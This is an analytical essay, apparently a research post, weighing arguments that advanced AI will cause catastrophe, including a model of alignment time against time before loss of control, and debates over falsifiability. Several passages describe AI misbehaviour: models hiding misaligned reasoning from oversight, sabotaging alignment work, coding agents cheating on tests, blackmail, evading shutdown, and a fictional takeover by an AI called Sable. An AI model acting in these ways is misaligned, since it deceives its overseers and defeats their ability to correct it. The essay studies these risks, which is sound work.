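Competition helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case but isn't essential to it, because their main claim is only about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. The forecast that somebody will build one needs more support, and MIRI adds in *The Problem* that a cautious project's decision to halt would not stop an incautious one. MIRI also gives training against oversight a supporting role in that essay, warning that developers who reject systems with dangerous patterns of thought during training may drive those thoughts "underground", where nobody will see them.

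Both of Christiano's scenarios require training against oversight, in a broad sense. In one, AI systems learn to score well on the measures people use to judge them. In the other, developers select systems that seem well behaved. A reliable check that nobody had optimized against would undermine both scenarios.

Some of these entries could reasonably be classified differently. The proxy scenario arguably requires competition, because a state that could slow down without falling behind might keep control of its own future. I have listed competition as helpful rather than required there because people who trust the wrong measures may never see a reason to slow down.

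No premise is required in all five rows. Alignment difficulty comes closest, and it and competition are the only premises that play some role in every row. If we count only takeovers by AI, which excludes the proxy scenario and gradual disempowerment, every remaining row requires both alignment difficulty and power-seeking.

### Losing control to obedient systems

Gradual disempowerment is the hard case for the view that every version of the argument needs alignment to be difficult, because people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. We could try to keep that view by broadening "alignment" to cover economies and states, which might count as misaligned when they stop serving people. Every version would then include the premise that something powerful is hard to align.

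The evidence would no longer support the premise if it were widened. Experiments with CoinRun agents or insecure code show how neural networks generalize from their training, but not whether a government funded by taxes from AI companies would still represent its citizens. The wider premise appears in every row only because it is vaguer, and much the same is true of the claim that people will fail to correct the problem in time.

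Alignment in the narrow sense still matters to gradual disempowerment, because well-aligned systems might warn their owners in time, though the owners might still fail to agree to stop. Greenblatt also connects alignment to gradual loss of control. His estimate of how good a future under human control would be assumes alignment good enough that this control does not slowly decay.

### The time needed and the time available

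The restatements have more in common if we look at how their premises combine. None of these writers sets out the argument this way, but most of the premises affect one of two quantities. Let T be the time people need to make AI systems safe, and L the time they have before they lose control, both counted from today. Catastrophe follows if

T > L.

For gradual disempowerment, T also includes the time needed to build institutions that keep people in charge.

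Alignment difficulty increases T, the time developers need to align AI. Fragility of value also increases T, because developers must get closer to human values before they can safely stop. Competition shortens L, the time before people lose control of AI, by bringing dangerous systems into use sooner. Irreversibility makes L finite, because if people could always recover from a failure, they could keep working for as long as they needed. Power-seeking and growing dependence on AI are two reasons why people would lose control.

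Training a model against oversight hides whether the model is aligned yet, so developers may stop too early even when they have enough time. For example, Anthropic proposes to audit a model during training, look for the cause of any misalignment, and go back and try again until the model appears well aligned. If training against the audits has made them unreliable, the model may appear aligned long before it is.

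L is the time before takeoff begins plus however much of the takeoff passes before people lose control, so it depends partly on takeoff speed. Dropping the assumption of a fast takeoff therefore changes L but doesn't remove a step from the argument. To see how much this matters, consider a made-up case in which T is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 20 years, takeoff begins in six months, and people lose control at the end of it.

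| Assumption | T in years | L in years | Chance that T exceeds L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff lasts a week | 1, 5 or 20 | About 0.5 | 100% |
| Takeoff lasts two and a half years | 1, 5 or 20 | 3 | 67% |
| The same, but rivals agree to wait seven more years | 1, 5 or 20 | 10 | 33% |
| The same as the second row, but value is less fragile and half the work is enough | 0.5, 2.5 or 10 | 3 | 33% |
| The same as the second row, but alignment is easy | 1 | 3 | 0% |
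| People can always recover from failure | 1, 5 or 20 | No limit | 0% |

A very fast takeoff makes catastrophe certain in this example because L is shorter than even the most optimistic value of T. Someone who accepts such a short L doesn't need to know how hard alignment is, provided that it takes at least a year. In the older argument, a fast takeoff also raised T. As Collier summarizes it, FOOM would warp whatever values developers tried to put into the AI, so they would have had to find values that could survive the process.

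The table leaves out the possibility that developers stop early. Suppose L is ten years. Suppose also that if the work takes five years, there is a one in four chance that developers wrongly think they have finished after two and deploy the system. The risk then rises from 33 to about 42 percent, although T and L have not changed.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. Without assuming a fast takeoff, a writer needs another premise to conclude that everyone will in fact die, which could be that the world will still look much like today's when somebody builds one. Shlegeris used to argue from that premise himself, until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds.

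A writer who expects years of powerful AI before superintelligence needs to add a different premise, that the changes in those years will not affect the outcome. Researchers might by then have much more experience with AI systems that take unintended harmful actions, and capable AI to help them. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this premise but barely defend it. He rejects it because he expects those years to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that nobody will use those opportunities to bring T below L.

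### Near certainty and substantial risk

The near-certain conclusion is that T will almost surely exceed L. The substantial-risk conclusion is that the chance of this is too high to accept. Suppose that L is equally likely to be 3 or 10 years, whatever T turns out to be. The chance of catastrophe is then

½ P(T > 3) + ½ P(T > 10).

The probability that solving alignment takes longer (T) than the time before people lose control (L) can reach 95 percent only if there is at least a 90 percent chance that T is more than ten years, even if T is certain to be more than three. A 20 percent chance that T is more than three years is enough for that probability to reach 10 percent. Near certainty requires T to exceed every plausible value of L, so a writer who claims near certainty has to rule out both quick success at alignment and a long delay before people lose control. To establish a substantial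 risk, a writer only has to show that T is fairly likely to exceed L.

MIRI's case has the right structure to support near certainty. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and his colleagues write that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and that they could easily see alignment taking multiple generations of researchers. If alignment takes fifty years (T) and such AI is at most twenty years away (L), catastrophe follows at any takeoff speed. Bensinger and his colleagues put the probability of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

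But T might also be short, even if it could easily be very long. To justify 90 percent, Bensinger and his colleagues must also rule out quick success, and they claim that the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade are extraordinarily low. One of their reasons is that they expect even a well-funded crash programme to fail, because few people can tell a good proposal from a fatal one and many have an incentive to oversell their own. This is a good reason to expect waste and delay, but we can't infer from it how much work remains. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents made progress on all ten alignment failures they worked on, makes quick success harder to rule out, at least for faults that people can measure.

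Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, leaves the value of T much more open. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he finds it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI will be trivial, but also that it will be extremely hard. He treats stopping other people from deploying dangerous systems as a separate problem, so success at alignment would not be enough. Someone this uncertain about T can't be nearly certain of catastrophe or dismiss it.

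Shlegeris would fully accept the weaker conclusion. He thinks it unclear whether humanity will survive, because none of the reasons for hope is conclusive and many of them depend on every company with dangerous models taking competent precautions. He also thinks AI systems well short of the superintelligence in the book could pose a substantial risk, and that people might deliberately hand control to them. In *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, he admitted that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover is, partly because his estimate of the risk had once been much higher.

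### Whether present work is insufficient

MacAskill and Bensinger argued over the two conclusions in September 2025, after MacAskill criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill puts the risk at 1 to 10 percent, depending on how it is defined. He favours pursuing many partial technical and political remedies at once, and thinks many of them would be useful and easy to carry out.

Bensinger listed what he thought had to go right for this optimism to hold. Alignment had to be easy enough for researchers to solve with help from AI, they had to have enough time, and the least careful companies had to behave responsibly or be stopped. He doubted that anyone could be more than 90 percent confident in the whole list, which would leave at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. Bensinger had misread MacAskill on some points, including whether MacAskill wanted governments to stand aside.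 But MacAskill was right in his main reply, that the book argues for more than a 10 percent chance of ruin. Bensinger's calculation supports a substantial risk but doesn't establish the near certainty that the book claims.

MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that present work will be insufficient, even with help from AI and extra time gained by restraining misaligned systems or making deals with them. Bensinger had complained, fairly, that critics misrepresent the book, which considers such work "insufficient, not irrelevant". But to say that the work will be insufficient is to say that T will exceed L, which is the conclusion the book has to support.

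Bensinger did offer some support for it by comparing slower progress to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. The extra time helps a little, but people who have no idea how their materials work will probably fail anyway. The comparison explains why a longer L doesn't help much if T is long enough, but it isn't evidence that T is long. Chemistry can't turn lead into gold at all, whereas nobody has shown that alignment is impossible with anything like present methods.

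He also doubted that AI could do much to shorten T. An AI assistant might be as stumped as its developers, or offer ideas that plainly fail. It might also mislead them by being confidently wrong, or sabotage the work because it understood that helping was against its interests. In his view, an AI too limited to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably also too limited to solve the problem. This is more plausible for developing a new theory of how minds work than for the many smaller tasks in alignment research, which weaker AI can already help with.

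How much AI helps with alignment matters a great deal because automation would also shorten L. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress at today's rate will happen in one. Suppose that at today's pace people would lose control in 10 years (L) and finish the work on alignment in 8 (T). If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, L falls to 2 years and T to 1.6, so the alignment work still finishes in time. But if half of the alignment work can't go any faster because people have to check it, T is 4.8 years, and people lose control before the work is done.

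The important factor is therefore how fast alignment research goes compared with the rest of AI research. A slowdown helps if it raises this ratio. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal by Kokotajlo, described its purpose as slowing AI only to the extent that this lets alignment research outpace general AI research.

Another participant in the exchange reversed MacAskill's question, asking why anyone should be confident that present work will be sufficient. This is a good question for people who think the risk is tiny, because an estimate of 1 percent requires 99 percent confidence that T will not exceed L, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for near certainty of catastrophe. But it doesn't answer MacAskill, because doubting that the work will succeed doesn't prove that it will fail.

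The two conclusions also favour different remedies. If T is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 20 years, modest measures that lengthen L from four years to six cut the risk from 67 to 33 percent. If T is certain to be fifty years, the same measures would not reduce the risk, and only a ban lasting decades would help. MacAskill prefers partial remedies and MIRI prefers a global halt partly because they have different views of T. They still agree to some extent, since MacAskill thinks the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable.

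Kraus (2025) reaches a similar verdict in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the website Lawfare. Two of the questions are how hard alignment is, which determines much of T, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Kraus notes that each obstacle in the book's story about Sable is also an opportunity for defence. Companies could guard their models against theft, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful AI writes. These defences would not improve the AI's goals, but they could lengthen L while researchers worked on those goals.

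The remaining question is what will happen before superintelligence arrives. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where people have already lived through job losses, autonomous weapons and other visible disruptions from AI. Public alarm could lead governments to intervene, and each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity responds badly to shocks, but Kraus thinks assessing that claim would take a book of its own. Like Collier, Kraus also doubts that there will be the sharp break between safe and dangerous systems that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

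Kraus calls Yudkowsky's confidence premature but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. If takeoff lasted only a week, the question about the years before superintelligence would matter much less, because governments and researchers could do little once takeoff had begun. Without that assumption, anyone who claims near certainty has to predict what governments and researchers will do over several years and how much alignment work will remain afterward.

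## Whether naming the premise makes the argument testable

The argument that catastrophe is nearly certain should be easier to test than it was when takeoff might last a week, because some of the predictions it requires could fail long before any catastrophe. Critics complain that its defenders don't make such predictions. We would at least know which predictions to ask for if someone named the premise that supports the conclusion.

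### The charge of unfalsifiability

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they think a theory about what training does to AI should make testable predictions about earlier systems, and they call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They also criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for not foreseeing today's language models, or predicting that AI with such skill in language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued that their theories had always been compatible with this. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the two either reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to be disproved.

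Friendly behaviour raises the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it acted that way and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everybody, and we rightly ignore the second possibility unless we have specific evidence of a plot. But the comparison leaves out that we know from long experience that people who could poison an office almost never do. We have no such experience of AI systems that could take over the world.

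Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely, if ever, catch them doing this in millions of daily conversations. If that counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable after all and has failed a test. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the test because a system too weak to win has little reason to try. Yet they say their theory predicts the blackmail, cheating and other misbehaviour seen in current models. They could argue that misbehaviour is more informative than friendliness because developers were trying to prevent it. That seems right, but if finding misbehaviour supports the theory, a thorough search that finds none must count at least slightly against it.

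### Theories that predict the same things

Kokotajlo, who holds a milder version of MIRI's view, replied to this kind of criticism that we can test a theory only against a rival. His example was a dog in a burning room. We can soon test the claim that the fire will grow and kill the dog against the claim that the fire will go out, but not against the claim that the fire will grow and somehow spare the dog. The two claims that the fire will grow predict the same things until the end, so neither is more testable than the other.

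On his account, pessimists made many predictions that most people rejected, such as that AI would reach human level within our lifetimes and would act as an agent rather than a tool. This is a good answer to the charge that they predicted nothing, but those predictions concern how capable AI would become, and plenty of optimists made them too. The predictions don't help us decide whether capable systems will have dangerous goals, or whether people will correct those goals in time.

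Another participant objected that one theory can be easier to refute than another. If one theory predicts that something will happen some day and another predicts that it never will, the event would refute the second, but no finite wait would refute the first. Kokotajlo answered that each day without the event is slight evidence against the first. He is right, provided that the theory gives the event a definite chance of happening by then. Suppose one theory gives catastrophe a 30 percent chance in every year after AI reaches some stated level, another gives it 1 percent, and we think the two equally likely. After five years without catastrophe, our confidence in the pessimistic theory should fall from 50 to about 15 percent, though if that theory is true, there is an 83 percent chance of catastrophe within those five years. But if the pessimists never name the level, they can always say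 that AI has not reached it.

A claim can also be hard to check without being false. If the claim that AI will kill everyone can't be tested, neither can the claim that it won't, so a rule against untestable claims would reject both. It is more reasonable to question high confidence. Someone who thinks the risk is too high to accept can point to how little anyone knows, but someone who is 95 percent sure of catastrophe needs to explain why they are so sure.

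Some defenders answer that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. We can't predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but we can be almost sure that it will have decayed within an hour. Physicists are confident of this because they have measured many atoms of the same kind, but nobody has observed other civilizations building superintelligence. Confidence about the endpoint therefore has to come from a theory about training, goals and control, and that theory should imply something about systems we can observe.

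One reader told Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If we can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers that current models could not carry out, we have reason to worry about future models that could. But a logical argument supports its conclusion only as strongly as we believe its premises, so a high estimate of the risk still requires evidence that the premises are true.

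### Premises and auxiliary assumptions

Even a clearly stated premise seldom predicts anything by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. His example was Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory that light consists of particles had implied the opposite, so many people took the result as proof that light is a wave. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about how water attracts the particles. The experiment showed that either the particle hypothesis or one of those assumptions was false, but not which. Physicists later returned to particles of light, with different assumptions about how they behave.

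The premise that alignment is hard works the same way. We can't use it to predict anything about next year's models without an auxiliary assumption, a further claim that connects the premise to the test. This might be that the difficulty already shows in models of that strength. If developers then align the models easily, a pessimist can drop the assumption and keep the premise by saying the models were too weak. If things go badly, an optimist can similarly blame careless developers or an unrealistic experiment. The reader who defended logical arguments complained that people dismiss demonstrations of bad behaviour as artificial. Sometimes they are right to, but a critic who would dismiss any possible demonstration makes optimism as hard to test as pessimism.

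Researchers who test rival theories against each other face this problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from a joint project in which supporters of competing theories of consciousness designed experiments that every theory would make a prediction about. Some theories could make predictions only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, so their supporters had little confidence in the result. These experiments also risked testing only peripheral claims. A test that Yudkowsky and Barnett both agreed on might have the same weakness.

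Even given Duhem's point, repeatedly protecting a theory from failed predictions can count against it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 that we judge a research programme by what happens when its supporters adjust it. A programme has a core that they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos thought these changes were legitimate as long as they led to new predictions, some of which came true. He called a programme "degenerating" if its supporters only changed their assumptions to fit what had already happened.

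Astronomy provides an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Saving Newton's theory with an extra planet was reasonable both times. Astronomers could tell success from failure because Le Verrier said where each planet should be.

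Lakatos allowed supporters of a theory to protect its central claims, but a restatement of the case for catastrophe may replace those claims while keeping the conclusion. This change can go unnoticed if the premise isn't named. Dropping fast takeoff is an ordinary repair if it was an auxiliary assumption, but if it was a central claim, writers who drop it should become less confident of the conclusion unless they have found new evidence for another premise.

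Dropping the assumption of fast takeoff should lead to new predictions, since gradual progress leaves years in which weaker systems can fail. Christiano's *What failure looks like* did better than most such arguments at providing them. It implied that AI systems would learn to do well on measurable goals at the expense of what people wanted, and coding agents have since cheated on their tests. But someone who expected developers to contain such failures could have predicted the cheating too, so it supports Christiano's account of how training goes wrong more than his claim that people will lose control as a result.

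### One prediction for each premise

The table gives one observable prediction for each premise. Each prediction is only as reliable as the auxiliary assumptions used to derive it, and defenders of a premise might prefer a different prediction.

| Premise | Prediction | What would count against it | Testable before an irreversible failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one chance | Developers who study one generation of models fail to foresee the worst faults of the next | Published forecasts of the next generation's faults keep proving accurate | Partly: nobody can rehearse the step to a system that could take over |
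| Alignment difficulty | Repairs developed on one generation often stop working on the next | The same repairs keep working, even on tests nobody used to develop them | Yes, for faults that show |
| Power-seeking | Agents trained on longer tasks more often seek access that their current task doesn't need | The rate stays flat or falls as training tasks get longer | Yes for small amounts of power, no for control of the world |
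| Fragility of value | As a system optimizes harder for a learned model of human values, people's ratings of the results rise and then collapse | The ratings level off and stay high, even far from the training examples | Partly: people can rate only results they understand |
| Competition | Companies cut safety work when a close rival appears | Companies accept delays longer than their lead | Yes, but there are few cases |
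| Training against oversight | After training on one check, a separate check finds more faults among the systems that pass the first | The separate check finds no more faults than before | Yes, if developers keep the separate check out of training |

The prediction about repairs shows how the two sides could settle the auxiliary assumptions in advance. Suppose a developer finds a training method that removes half of the cheating in this year's model. Before the developer trains next year's model, both sides would agree to reuse the method without redesigning it, and to count it as still working if it removes at least 40 percent of the cheating on a new test. They would also agree that the new model is strong enough for the test to count. Otherwise a pessimist could dismiss a success by saying the model was too weak, and an optimist could dismiss a failure by saying the developer had applied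 the method badly.

Chen's experiment with automated researchers was a mild version of this test, since its repairs also worked on larger models. But a new generation might differ more than a larger model does, because it might learn from different data or work alone for much longer. A better test would cover several generations and include some faults that nobody had tried to repair.

Some of the other predictions are easy to test incorrectly. An agent that asks for more access on a long task may need it, so the power-seeking test has to count only access that doesn't help with the task. Companies' announcements are a poor measure of competitive pressure. A better test would compare how long they spend on safety tests when a rival is one month behind and when it is a year behind, though they would have to disclose those figures to somebody.

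### How much one result should change

A successful test can change our view of a premise a lot and our view of the conclusion much less. Suppose we think it equally likely that alignment is hard or easy. Suppose also that a repair has a 30 percent chance of working on the next generation if alignment is hard and an 80 percent chance if it is easy. If the repair works, the probability that alignment is hard becomes

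(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.27.

Now suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 60 percent if alignment is hard and 10 percent if it is easy. Before the test, the overall estimate is 35 percent. After the repair works, it is

0.27 × 0.6 + 0.73 × 0.1,

or about 24 percent. Our belief that alignment is hard fell by 23 percentage points, but our estimate of catastrophe fell by only 11. It moves half as far because learning whether alignment is hard changes the risk by 50 points out of a possible 100. If the repair had failed, the belief would have risen to 78 percent and the estimate to 49.

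For someone who thinks the risk is 0.2 percent if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy, the same result would reduce the overall estimate from 0.1 to about 0.05 percent. This person and the pessimist could agree on what the test showed and still be far apart on how likely catastrophe is. The calculation assumes that the result changes only the probability that alignment is hard. If it also showed that developers were careful, or that their tests were reliable, the estimate could move further.

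Auxiliary assumptions make test results less informative, but we can calculate by how much if people state the assumptions in advance. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the models are too weak for the difficulty to show, in which case the repair has an 80 percent chance of working even if alignment is hard. After a success, the probability that alignment is hard then falls to 43 percent instead of 27, and after a failure it rises to 67 percent instead of 78.

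It is much worse for a pessimist to think of the assumption only after a success. If the repair works, the pessimist says that the models were too weak and stays at 50 percent. If it fails, the pessimist accepts the result and moves to 78 percent. Since the repair has a 55 percent chance of working, the pessimist's estimate after the test would average about 63 percent. But nobody can consistently expect a test to raise their estimate, because anyone who did should have raised it already. An optimist who explains away only the failures makes the same mistake. Naming a premise therefore helps only if its defenders also state their assumptions before the test.

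### An adversarial collaboration

The most thorough attempt to find questions that would settle the disagreement followed a 2022 forecasting tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views. This may have been because the two sides had not engaged closely enough or understood each other.

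To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They describe the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online and met one-on-one with members of the opposite group to summarize each other's views.

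The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

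These estimates concern a narrower event than the catastrophe in most of the restatements. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI would not count. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 32 percent and 1 percent.

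The participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's estimates. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. The table shows the median answers to five questions, one of which mentions ARC Evals, a research group now called METR.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
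|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| A panel chosen by the concerned group finds that a theoretical solution to alignment has won wide agreement | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Peer-reviewed studies show instrumental convergence in at least four AI models | 65% | 21% | 14% | 0.15% |
| A developer disables an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
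| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |

The question about ARC Evals did the most to bring the two sides together. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap for the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5 percent. If evaluators found all three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to 1 percent. If they hadn't found them by 2030, the concerned group would worry somewhat less.

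Several questions together might close more of the gap than one, though the project didn't ask people to suppose that several events had happened. If ten independent questions each removed 5 percent of the remaining gap, about 60 percent of the original gap would be left. Real questions overlap, so ten of them would probably remove less. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent also can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of raising that estimate to 1 percent or higher.

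Naming a premise may not settle the argument, as the question about a solution to alignment shows. Such a solution would reduce the concerned group's median from 25 to 2 percent, so their conclusion depends heavily on alignment being hard. The sceptics' median would not change, because they mainly doubted that so many things could go wrong before 2100 and that anything could easily kill every human. A solution to alignment would have little bearing on either doubt.

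Stating a premise more precisely didn't guarantee a useful question either. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but the median person in each said that four published demonstrations of it would not change their estimate. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who judged whether a model had really shown the behaviour. The question about a developer disabling an expensive system was among the most informative for the sceptics, who were more interested in what happened to valuable systems in the real world than in whether researchers could produce an effect.

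Opponents may also imagine different events when they answer the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists shutdown. A worried participant may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures a trivial case that only technically meets the definition. People could also interpret the Hugging Face attack differently, as practice for an escape or as an elaborate attempt to cheat on a test. For such an event to test the argument, they would have to agree in advance on what motive the agents must have and how investigators would establish it.

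Each group's most informative question was whether people who thought like its members would change their minds. The concerned group would reduce its median to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030. This is a sensible way to allow for evidence that nobody can foresee, but the named researchers would still have to work out which observations should persuade them.

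The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important intellectual fields by 2100. The concerned group put the chance that AI would lead to one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how long people would stay in charge after AI became powerful. A writer who drops the assumption of fast takeoff needs to address that period, and questions about it might divide the two groups more clearly than another demonstration of bad behaviour would.

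The results come from only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, and the forecasts predate the incidents of 2026. But their failure to converge was not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which may be a more realistic aim than agreement about the probability of catastrophe.

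### Tests on systems that cannot take over

The gap Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize also limits these tests, since people can safely run them only on systems that can't take over. A repair might keep working for ten generations of models because none of them had a real opportunity to seize control, then fail on the eleventh because it had one.

We can add this doubt to the earlier example by assuming only a 50 percent chance that alignment is equally difficult for weak and dangerous systems. Otherwise, results from weak systems are no evidence about dangerous ones, for which alignment is still equally likely to be hard or easy. One successful repair then lowers the estimate of catastrophe from 35 percent to 29 percent, rather than to 24 percent. After five independent successes, we would be more than 99 percent sure that alignment was easy for weak systems, but our estimate of catastrophe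 would still be about 23 percent, and further successes could not bring it below 22.5 percent.

The same doubt also weakens evidence of danger, so a failed repair would raise the estimate to 42 percent instead of 49. Anyone who discounts a model's friendly behavior because the model can't take over should also be cautious about treating a similar model's misbehavior as evidence of how a superintelligence would act.

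More tests of the same kind can't remove the doubt, because the doubt is about whether such tests are relevant. Gradual progress helps somewhat, since developers can keep testing systems slightly closer to the dangerous level and see whether the results change. But the last step remains untested, because a clever system would probably recognize a fake opportunity to take control.
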